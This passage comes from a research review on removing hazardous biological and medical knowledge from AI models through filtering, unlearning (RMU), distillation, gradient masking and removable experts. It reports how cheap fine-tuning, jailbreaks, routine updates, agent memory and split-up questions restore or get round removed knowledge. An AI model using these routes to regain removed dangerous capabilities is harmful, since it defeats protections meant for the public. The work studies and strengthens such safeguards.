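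The compute needed for restoration is the number of tokens multiplied by the operations per token, and both rise with model size. The largest model needs about four times as many operations per token as the next largest. Larger models need more tokens because they start further behind, which outweighs their faster learning. Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer, since they learn more from each step.

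The total stayed low because the further training only had to supply the missing viral sequences, which are less than 1% of the corpus. A filtered model has already learned what proteins in general look like. The largest model needed roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to catch up, at most about 0.4% of its pretraining tokens. Pretraining it would cost around $19,000 at the same rates, but the developer of an open-weight model has already paid for that. The cost of the further training is no obstacle for protein models of today's usual size, though Maiwald and colleagues think it could become one for much larger models.

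Restoration sometimes cost less than the table suggests. The largest model regained its ability to rank viral mutations for about $16 to $23. At 650 million weights, restoring performance on viruses from official lists of dangerous pathogens took less than half the computing needed for the group in the table. Recovery was fairly complete. When Maiwald and colleagues gave the restored 3-billion-weight model and the unfiltered one the same extra training on laboratory data, the two ended within 0.001 of each other on viral mutations. However, the restored models' predictions for non-viral proteins were slightly worse, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats at 650 million weights.

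Training on harmless data also recovered part of the loss. When the team trained the filtered 3-billion-weight model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral data, it closed 33%. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so the filtered one remained behind. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, further training on Wikipedia left the biothreat scores unchanged. This is probably because viral and non-viral proteins obey the same physics, while most Wikipedia articles are unrelated to virology. How well a filter's effect lasts through ordinary further training may therefore depend on how much the removed subject has in common with those that remain.

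### The genome model Evo 2

Developers had released models with this kind of filter before anyone measured its effects so closely. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). As they intended, the model was poor at predicting the effects of changes in human viruses. ESM3-open is a protein model trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its predictions also got worse for viral proteins and changed little elsewhere.

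Two groups have since tested how well Evo 2's exclusion holds. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Pannu and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on viral genomes could improve some of the model's dual-use abilities. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the model predicted viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes). In some cases, further training quickly restored the excluded knowledge. The study also found signs that the model's internal activity already carried some dual-use information despite the exclusion, and concluded that filtering alone is not enough.

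Neither group could tell how much the filter had achieved, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. A low score on viral genomes may come from the missing data, or viral genomes may just be hard to predict. For the same reason, it is unclear whether further training brought Evo 2 all the way or only part of the way to the performance it would have had without the exclusion. Maiwald and colleagues could settle this for their own models because they had also trained unfiltered versions.

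### Relearning cost as a measure

With an unfiltered twin available, relearning cost has an exact definition:

R(f) = the smallest c for which S(c) ≥ f · S*

Here S* is the unfiltered model's score, S(c) is the filtered model's score after an amount c of further training, and f is the fraction of the unfiltered score that counts as recovery. The amount c can be measured in tokens, operations, chip-hours or dollars. Maiwald and colleagues set f to 1, and the inequality reverses for their error measure, where lower is better. On a multiple-choice test, it makes sense to subtract the chance score from both scores first. On the corrected questions in Deep Ignorance, for example, random guessing scores 25%, which is 58% of the unfiltered model's 43%.

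The result also depends on how recovery is defined. Maiwald and colleagues mostly count a model as restored when its average catches up. At the end of the further training, up to two of the 45 viral datasets in one of their tests still lagged by more than 0.05 in correlation, with the worst lagging by 0.136. Requiring every dataset to catch up would take more training, possibly more than any of their runs included.

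Whether larger models need more or less training to recover can depend on how that training is measured. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more, as a share of their pretraining tokens, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed less. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models all had the same number of pretraining tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which makes the same amount of recovery training a smaller share for those models. That may explain much of the disagreement, though text and proteins could also differ.

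Developers more often report a single test score taken before any tampering, such as the 33% relative drop in accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured at Anthropic. Such a score doesn't measure how well a safeguard withstands further training, so it can rank safeguards in the wrong order. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a strong unlearning method. Before further training, the RMU model was much worse at medical text than the filtered models. But at 1.8 billion weights, it needed 13 times fewer tokens than the best filtered model to catch up with the unfiltered model.

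Researchers also commonly use a fixed attack budget, training the model further for a set amount and reporting its final score. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 305 million tokens, and their filtered models had still not caught up, so that figure is only a lower limit on the training needed for relearning. Fixed budgets also make studies hard to compare, because a safeguard tested with a large budget in one paper may look weaker than one tested with a small budget in another, even if it is not. However, they take much less compute and don't require a matching model trained without filtering.

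### Token-level filtering and compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford use another measure, compute slowdown, and their largest figure for it is 7,000. Their filter removes single tokens because a mostly harmless document can contain a few sentences about the unwanted subject, and dropping the whole document wastes the rest. To label tokens, they ran an existing language model over sample texts together with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a short description. About 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token.

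Labelling a whole corpus this way would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on the labels and used it to label the corpus instead. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, since the word "virus" means something else in an article on computer security. It disagrees with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, the filter became much less effective. In larger models, a stricter threshold made up for a poor classifier, but it also made the models somewhat worse at other subjects.

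They trained text models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on the filtered corpus. The largest scored near chance on two medical exams and lost nothing noticeable in other subjects except a little biology. They then calculated

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

where C is the computing that went into training the filtered model, L is its error on medical text, and C₀(L) is the computing at which an unfiltered model reaches the same error. For the 1.8-billion-weight model the slowdown was more than 7,000 when they replaced medical tokens with a blank marker, and about 30 when they removed whole documents. So after its full training, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with a seven-thousandth of the training. Their models span only about two orders of magnitude in computing, so the larger figure probably relies on extending the unfiltered models' trend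 well below the smallest one.

The 7,000-fold slowdown overstates how much harder filtering makes it to get the knowledge back, because it assumes ordinary pretraining on a general corpus, where little of the text is medical. Somebody who wants to restore medical knowledge can train on medical text alone. When Rathi and Radford tested this, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned one to catch up with the unfiltered model, and the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. Token filtering beats document filtering by a factor of about nine on this measure, compared with more than 200 for slowdown, but that is still a large improvement.

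Token filtering also helped when Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with blank markers refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, while the document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the gains from scale may not last, because a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few passages that slip past the filter, or from examples that a search tool puts in its prompt.

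### Two costs on one scale

The protein result and the attack budget in Deep Ignorance both convert to dollars. Maiwald and colleagues assume $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, based on market rates when they wrote. Their most expensive recovery took an estimated 12 to 20 chip-hours, which gives the $47 to $79. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200 chips, a later type, for which Maiwald and colleagues assume $5 an hour:

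2 chips × 17 hours × $5 = $170

Maiwald and colleagues read the 17 hours as the total for four training runs, so one full run would take close to 10 chip-hours and cost about $50. If each run took 17 hours, one would cost $170. On either reading, complete recovery in the protein models cost about as much as a test that the text models passed.

The two figures are still not strictly comparable, mainly because the protein models had caught up by the end and the filtered text models had not. So $50 to $170 is a minimum for the text models, and nobody knows the full price. O'Brien and colleagues also used a much smaller share of tokens, about 0.06% of pretraining, against roughly 0.25% to 0.4% in the largest protein model. If text models needed the same share as the protein model, recovery would take about five to seven times the budget in Deep Ignorance and cost between about $200 and $1,300,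 but no one has tested this.

The measurements of cost and performance also differ. The protein cost comes from a count of operations and an assumed chip speed of 34% of the peak, whereas the text cost comes from the hours a run actually took. The protein study tracked prediction error on held-out sequences, and the text study tracked answers to exam questions. Neither cost includes the data. Protein sequences are mostly free to download, but data for the text models could cost many times as much as the chips.

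### What the price leaves out for agents

Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of finding and preparing data, which they think is reasonable for proteins but perhaps not for other subjects. If the data are public, open weights and an inexpensive chip are enough to restore the missing ability. Jaspreet Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote one of the tests of Evo 2, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive biological data but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously. She added that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk, so they guess. The protein study gives some support to data controls, because its models needed sequences from a viral family to predict that family well. Restricting a few families could therefore limit ability in those families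 without affecting other research. Text is harder to control because knowledge of a subject is scattered across papers, lectures and forum posts, which an agent can easily search and sort.

The dollar figure also leaves out skill. Maiwald and colleagues point out that some people who could afford the chips may not know how to train a model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a non-expert who undid Evo 2's exclusion over a weekend with a coding agent's help, though it rates the actual risk from this as low. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, which tests whether agents can re-create a biological AI tool when its developers have published only limited information. AISI expects agents to get better at this, which would also make keeping a tool's weights private less effective.

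Relearning cost is also limited by its definition, which covers only a deliberate project in which somebody collects a dataset and trains on it until the score recovers. An agent can regain a subject without such a project, and the open-book test in Deep Ignorance suggests that a search may be enough. Maiwald and colleagues did not test anything similar, but they suspect that filtering would be less effective for protein models that look up related sequences as they work. If an agent picks up the removed subject through its notes or routine retraining, the expense is part of its ordinary running costs, which a fine-tuning test on the released weights does not estimate.

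## Unlearned models whose weights keep being updated

Further training on Wikipedia was enough to undo circuit breaking, a method that leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights. Whether unlearning survives later updates better than circuit breaking depends on how the unlearning method changes the weights.

### How RMU works

The usual example is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* along with the WMDP test questions. As a language model reads, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to produce useless hidden states there for hazardous text and unchanged ones for other text. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, write the objective, which training makes as small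 as possible, as

L = E_forget ‖φ(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖φ(t) − φ₀(t)‖²

Here φ(t) is the hidden state of token t at the chosen layer, and E is an average over the tokens of the forget or retain texts. The vector u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far along it the hidden states should go. φ₀(t) is the hidden state before unlearning, and α sets how much the second term counts.

To lower the first term, the model has to give every hazardous token roughly the same hidden state, c·u. Later layers then receive almost no information about the text and cannot answer questions on it. The second term penalizes any change to hidden states on ordinary text. In the version that Jin and colleagues use, training alters only a few early layers, so the later layers keep whatever they stored about the hazardous subject but no longer receive their usual input on it.

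RMU works well when measured immediately after unlearning. On Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights, it lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 44.1% and left the MMLU score at 82.4%.

### Hidden or erased knowledge

In 2024 several groups recovered knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites one group that got past RMU with hand-written jailbreaks and another that recovered facts from a different unlearned model by changing the format of the questions. A failed attack doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since another attack might succeed. Retraining a model on the forgotten facts doesn't show whether it still had them, because the retraining may simply teach them again.

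Deeb and Roger first defined what it means for unlearning to remove information. Suppose a model has learned the answer to a question nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should be the same, apart from chance variation, as if the model had learned and then unlearned the other year. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another.

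Nobody can measure that directly in a large network, so they designed a test that approximates it. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since the retraining facts say nothing about the test facts, any recovery must come from the weights. They compare the result with the original model after the same retraining:

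recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

The tests mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a term that protects other knowledge, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the method had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. The forgotten facts still came back when RMU was made strong enough to wreck those abilities. The recovery rate slightly overstates recovery because its formula doesn't subtract the 25% that a model would score by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is 83% of the original's lead over chance.

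The results were different for one set of facts, the random birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. RMU still only hid these facts, but the recovery rate was below 35% with the other two methods. Knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning may be stored more superficially in the weights, though they tried only one such dataset. Researchers who test an unlearning method on facts they planted in the model may therefore overrate it.

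The test can miss hidden knowledge, for instance if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some facts would not uncover the others. It also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it can't be used for skills such as programming. These limits hardly matter for the 2024 methods, because the test found most of the knowledge anyway.

### Why ordinary training undoes suppression

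The attacker in Deeb and Roger's test has some of the forgotten facts, but fine-tuning on unrelated data can also be enough to restore forgotten knowledge. Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Doshi and Stickland to this effect, and measured it on three recent open-weight models. They trained each unlearned model on 250 million tokens of general instruction data with the life-science parts removed. On Intern-S2, RMU had cut the WMDP-Bio score from 83.4% to 37.4%, and the training raised it to 82.0%. The same training changed the original model's score by only about one point, so most of the recovered knowledge had probably remained in the weights.

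Training after RMU minimizes the ordinary loss on new text, and that loss doesn't reward the model for keeping its hidden states scrambled on hazardous text. The weights that RMU changed also process ordinary text, so updates on harmless text change them again. Harmless scientific or technical text probably also pulls the early layers back towards processing similar text normally, including hazardous text, so that usable hidden states reach the later layers, which never lost the hazardous knowledge.

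The training reversed less of the unlearning in the cybersecurity part of WMDP. RMU had lowered Qwen3.5's score from 57.6% to 27.5%, and the training raised it to 40.6%, which is still a large change for an update that nobody intended as an attack. Developers use this kind of instruction data, so this test is closer to a routine update than the Wikipedia test was.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

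Even if unlearning makes a model's outputs match those of a model that never saw the material, its weights may still hold some of that material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model of 100 million weights on English and Korean text, with Korean as the subject to forget, and a second one on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model regained it much faster than the English-only model learned it. An experiment with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills gave the same result.

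A network that started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This kind of copying is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. The new network, called the student, learns only from the outputs of the old one, called the teacher, so it doesn't pick up any Korean that the teacher retains but that no longer appears in its outputs.

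Distilling into a completely fresh network costs nearly as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, which needs labels on less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Next comes deliberate damage to a copy of the unlearned model:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (none of the old weights left). Finally, the damaged copy trains on ordinary unlabelled text to match the unlearned model's outputs, until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the subjects to keep. The text can include Korean documents, because the copy learns only the unlearned model's uninformative predictions for them.

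More damage takes more repair but makes the model more resistant to relearning. At the strongest setting, UNDO models resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. After 500 steps of retraining on the forgotten material, earlier methods designed for robustness had lost much of their effect, while UNDO had lost less. The student also inherits the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, the model unlearned with RMU kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for a rival method, and distilling from the RMU model gave a less robust result.

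The evidence is weaker on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version (α = 0.25) to Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. The model relearned more slowly, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. They attribute these results to the short repair, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

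A thoroughly distilled model should hold up under harmless updates about as well as a filtered one, since little hidden knowledge remains for them to uncover. But the developer would have to repeat the distillation for each new version descended from a model that still contains knowledge of the subject. At the strongest setting, each repeat would take more than half the compute of a pretraining run.

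### Giving the unwanted subject its own part of the network

A filter depends on labels, and the model learns from every hazardous document the filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a method for training with imperfect labels. It builds on gradient routing, a 2024 technique that controls which weights each training example can change.

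Before pretraining, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In their larger experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other units. Training then treats the data in three ways:

- Text that the classifier confidently labels as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that it confidently labels as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
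- Text with no confident label trains the whole network in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good, and the subject goes with them.

The unlabelled text is where the method gains on filtering. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize, unwanted text that nobody labelled also changes mainly those weights, because they are the ones that help to predict it. To measure how much slips through, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They define

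leakage = E / M

where M is the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in training, and E is the number of Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much as the masked model still knows after deletion. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, M was 144 million and E was 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition. It fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, a promising trend over a narrow range of very small models.

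They also trained 254-million-weight models on English Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject, then retrained them on biology articles mixed with other text. The table shows how many biology tokens each model needed to match an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology tokens to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter removing biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter also removing medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
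| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The pretraining corpus of 3.7 billion tokens contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The masked model thus needed about two thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model was pretrained on, which looks more like learning the subject for the first time than recovering hidden knowledge.

Masking has only a small advantage over filtering here, and part of that advantage comes from the masked model being somewhat weaker. Masking lowered computing efficiency on general knowledge by about 5% to 6%. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a filtered one that was equally weak on general text, the two recovered at about the same rate in the later stages. Masking also has to begin with pretraining, so developers can't apply it to an existing model.

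### Removable experts

REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), Jin and colleagues' method, applies the same principle to a finished model. It requires a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token (eight out of 256 in Qwen3.5). Because experts are separate units, a developer can add or delete them.

REX finds the experts in each layer that the router picks much more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It copies eight of them as new, removable experts and weakens the originals. Training then continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the removable experts, and ordinary text is processed without them, so the hazardous knowledge left in the original experts is not reinforced and fades. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous tokens to the removable experts and other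 tokens elsewhere. The developer then deletes the removable experts and runs a light round of RMU on what remains. To train the model further, the developer restores the deleted experts, trains the complete model, and deletes them again before the public release.

The table gives WMDP-Bio scores before and after training on the 250 million tokens of general instruction data. For the last column, Jin and colleagues trained the public version directly, without putting the experts back.

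| Model | Original | RMU, before → after | REX, before → after | REX after training without the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% → 78.3% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% → 60.8% | 33.6% → 41.3% | 55.7% |

REX did best on all three, and the complete model with its experts stayed nearly as good at biology as the original, so a developer can offer it to vetted researchers. The public model lost some general ability. After training, the public Qwen3.5 scored 78.7% on MMLU, while the original scored 82.2% after the same training. Before that training, most of the loss was in subjects close to biology.

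The last column gives the scores when training continued without the removable experts. It matters for open-weight models because a company that downloads the public version does not have those experts, so its own fine-tuning would resemble this column more than the REX column. On Qwen3.5, deleting the experts lowered the score only to 62.9%, and the light round of RMU lowered it further. When training continued without the experts, the score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly where it had been before RMU. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern (64.3% after deletion and 64.6% after continued training). In both models, ordinary training reversed the effect of RMU but not that of the deletion. The low scores in the REX column apply to a developer who keeps the experts and does all the updating.

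The scores are also hard to interpret because they come from the uncorrected WMDP-Bio test, on which a model can score 50% or more from the answer options alone. A capable model that scores 30% or 40% is failing even to use patterns in the options, as one would expect if RMU scrambles what the model reads. Some of the later rise may therefore come from the model regaining its ability to use those patterns, not its knowledge of biology.

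### Safin-1.5 and removal across repeated updates

*Safin-1.5* (2026), a report by the Safin team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, builds REX into a model that its developers intend to keep updating. The team argue that unlearning before a single release already carries the risk that the knowledge returns, and that with round after round of updates each one is another chance for it to do so. They measure durability by how much of the removal is left after further training:

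kept share = (W₀ − W_after) / (W₀ − W_before)

W₀ is the original model's WMDP score, and the other two are the treated model's scores before and after the training. After 250 million tokens of general training, REX kept 90.0% of its removal in biology, compared with 3.4% for the same light RMU recipe on its own and 40.0% when the team trained the public version directly. The cybersecurity figures were 89.9%, 43.6% and 57.5%. REX used the same set of removable experts for both subjects.

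The update procedure finds successful attacks on the current model, tries several training recipes against them, and accepts the one that improves safety most. The team trains the complete model but attacks and evaluates the public version, which lacks the removable experts. An update must improve safety, and the model's willingness to answer harmless requests and ability to follow instructions must fall no more than a set tolerance below the first model's levels. Comparing with the first model rather than the previous one keeps small losses from adding up over many rounds.

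The team measures hazardous knowledge for every candidate update but doesn't use the result to decide whether to accept it. They could easily add a limit fixed to the first model's score. After one round of safety updates, the public model's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 40.8% to 43.7%. Both scores are far below the original 82.6%, but one round is too few to tell whether rises of this size would accumulate. The developer also has to store the complete model as the starting point for the next round, and anyone who stole it would get all the hazardous knowledge missing from the public model.

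### What theory says about forgetting and retention

Continual learning is training on a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Unlearning wants the opposite for selected tasks, and Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, analyse how the two aims conflict. They use certified unlearning, an idea from privacy research. It compares the model after deletion with a model that learned only the remaining tasks, with random noise added to the weights of both. Deletion counts as certified if, for every set O of possible weights,

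Pr(unlearned model in O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model in O) + δ

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are small, nobody can tell from the weights which of the two models they have.

In their setting, the model learns each task by minimizing the loss on the new data plus (λ/2)‖w − w_previous‖², a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. A large λ protects old tasks. Hu and colleagues prove that the trace a deleted task leaves in the weights, after k further tasks, is at most

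(L/λ) · ρᵏ, with ρ = λ/(μ + λ)

L limits how steeply the loss can change, and μ is a lower limit on its curvature. The developer has to add noise in proportion to this bound, which makes the model worse at everything. If L and μ are both 1, the bound after ten further tasks is about 0.001 with λ = 1. With λ = 9, which protects old tasks much better, it is about 0.039, or 40 times as much. Settings that protect old tasks therefore also preserve traces of what the model was supposed to forget.

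This fading requires μ to be positive, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is generally not true of large neural networks. If μ is negative, ρ is greater than 1 and the bound grows with each new task, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model will gradually lose a deleted subject through further learning.

Hu and colleagues also give a more precise method, which stores curvature information for each task and uses it to subtract the task's effect later. They tested it on an image-recognition model that learned 30 tasks in turn, training only its last three layers, about 420,000 weights. The resulting model was about ten times closer to a fully retrained one than the model left to forget naturally, and the method took less than a third of the time of retraining. Deleting tasks out of order roughly doubled the error. The test was also much smaller in scale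 than a language model with billions of weights.

Another approach uses later training to help with the removal. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) warn that learning after a deletion may reactivate what the deletion was meant to remove. Their method scores each weight by its importance for the data to keep and for the data to delete. It resets weights that matter only for the deleted data to random values and reuses them for the next task, which overwrites them. They tested it mostly on small image models and say that overwriting is not guaranteed to complete the removal.

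### New lessons on the same subject

All of these methods try to remove every trace of old knowledge, but they offer much less protection against new data that teach the same thing. Certified unlearning, by definition, requires only that the model resemble one trained on the remaining tasks. If a later task covers the deleted subject again, the comparison model learns it too, so the guarantee still holds even though the unlearned model has regained the knowledge.

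At best, distillation and masking make an unlearned model need as much training to relearn the removed material as a filtered model needs to learn it. Both teams judge success by comparison with a model that never saw the material, and such a model can still learn it, as the filtered protein models did.

Deployed models can readily learn new facts. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *In-Cell Learning*) trained new facts into compressed releases of Qwen3 and Gemma, in which each weight is rounded to one of sixteen levels. Many slightly different weights round to the same level, and the team used that leeway to store the facts. The models learned 83% to 99% of a set of harmless real facts, and on six of the releases the team had first confirmed that the models did not know them. The models could also combine facts from separate sentences to answer questions that the training text never spelled out.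 After five later updates, a model kept only 19.3% of its first batch, or 84.8% if the training kept repeating samples of earlier material.

Rounding the updated weights again reproduces the original file bit for bit, and the update is distributed as a separate file. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage for companies that need a fixed, certified release, but they note that tests of the original model do not apply to the updated one. An inspector who checked only that the released file was unchanged would miss everything the running model had learned since.

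Selective gradient masking and REX offer some protection against a model learning the removed subject from new data, as long as the developer keeps the reserved weights or removable experts in place during training. The model should then store most of what it learns from later text on that subject in those parts, even if nobody labelled the text, and lose it when they are removed at the next release. The Spanish experiment supports this for pretraining with up to 40% of the unwanted text unlabelled. The evidence for later updates is weaker, because Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science data from their further training, which left little hazardous text for the experts to learn from. The protection also ends when somebody else trains the model. It doesn't cover information in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their masked models to be as vulnerable to that as filtered ones.

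## Agents with fixed weights and a growing memory

An agent can gain knowledge over time even if its model's weights never change. It stores records of past work, short lessons and working code outside the weights, in the saved state s defined earlier. When a new task arrives, a search picks out the entries that seem relevant, and the software around the model copies them into the prompt, where the model reads them like any other text.

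### From a skill library to shared notes

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an early agent of this kind that plays the video game Minecraft. It used OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights they could not change. GPT-4 wrote a short program for each task, such as making a stone shovel, and revised it using any errors the game returned. Once a second copy of GPT-4 judged that the program had worked, the system saved it in a skill library, indexed by a description of what it did. For each new task, the system fetched the five programs with the closest descriptions, and GPT-4 could build on them in new code.

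The library helped little with simple tools and more with harder tasks. In a new game world with four unfamiliar tasks, Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs and needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and needed 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT, another agent, failed all 12 runs on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's library. These are small samples. GPT-4 also already had a good deal of Minecraft knowledge, so the library mostly let it reuse code instead of working it out again.

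In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested Spark, a shared memory service made by their firm, The Memory Company, on a task that requires knowledge the model lacks. Their agent serves simulated bank customers, and succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The bank's rules are spread across about 700 policy documents. The agent can search these whether or not it has Spark, so any gain from memory comes on top of ordinary search.

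The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times, starting with an empty store. In one version it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. In another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. It then wrote a rule in the form "when the customer's situation is X, do Y". The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No memory | Memory, told only the outcome | Memory, with corrections | Reading the other model's store |
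|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth, while the version without memory solved about the same number each time. The customer's exact words varied between attempts, but the tasks were the same, and Tablan and colleagues did not test new types of task. The lessons the agent stored seem to have been narrow, because when it first met a late task, it already had rules from most of the earlier ones and they gave it no visible advantage.

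Agents are generally still mediocre at building on their own experience. *Continual Learning Exam* gives agents with frozen weights a series of professional assignments, with later assignments drawing on earlier ones. The best of 17 set-ups passed 47.67% of the levels. Detailed feedback and one chance to resubmit added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

### One banking rule

Task 050, one of the 97 banking tasks, shows how knowledge can spread without reaching any model's weights. Without memory, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each failed all four attempts. Mistral also failed all four when it was told only that it had been wrong. When it received corrections, it failed once, wrote down the rule, and succeeded on the next three attempts.

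Tablan and colleagues then froze Mistral's store and let Claude Sonnet 5 search it without adding anything. Claude had never received the correction, but it solved the task in all four attempts. Mistral did the same with the store that Claude had built. Somebody gave the agent the answer in the first step, so it didn't really discover the solution. But such corrections are common in offices, where a colleague edits a draft or a supervisor closes a ticket with the right resolution.

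Testing the two models' weights before and after would have revealed no change, because the files are the same and each model still fails the task every time without the store. Relearning the task through further training on banking text would also take the same amount of training before and after. A filter on the training corpus could not have caught Mistral's note, because the agent wrote it after training ended. To find the rule, a tester would have to run the model with its store or read the store.

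This task is a favourable example. On the 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone but Claude solved at least once while building its store, Mistral succeeded in about 31% of its attempts when reading that store. A rule for one customer request also fits in a sentence or two, while restoring a whole removed science would take a great many entries and some skill in combining them.

### The argument from reintroduction

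Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that unlearning cannot control what a model does with a subject. They count the weights, the prompt and anything the model can retrieve as its knowledge. Unlearning changes only the weights, so a model may still be able to carry out a task that is described in its prompt. They call this return of removed knowledge "ununlearning". They conclude that a developer who wants to keep a model away from a subject must also continuously monitor its prompts and outputs.

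The argument applies only to unlearning that aims to control content. Unlearning can still help someone who wants their personal data out of a model's training.

The argument meets the same objection as the open-book test, that a person who can supply the missing text hardly needs the model. The labour that agents contribute is one reason to doubt this, and shared memory is another. In the banking experiment, Claude's simulated customer supplied no part of the rule, which another agent had stored earlier. A person can benefit from reintroduced knowledge without having found it or even knowing that it is there.

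A better objection is that a model may fail to use a text in its context. On the banking benchmark, the best published models solve only about 40% of tasks when the relevant policy documents are already in the prompt. The open-book test of the filtered biology models asked for single facts, which is much easier. The 2024 argument is therefore sound in principle, but it leaves open how much a given model can do with a given text, which probably increases with each generation of models. A good memory may also help more than the original documents, since a tested rule gives the right action directly.

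Shumailov and colleagues are not very hopeful about the alternatives either. Whether a question is harmful can depend on its context, so no filter on prompts and answers will catch everything, and a user can split a forbidden question into harmless ones. A developer could instead train the model to treat a subject as off limits, but that requires foreseeing the harmful uses, and a refusal may show the user which recipes are dangerous.

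### What search and memory do to refusals

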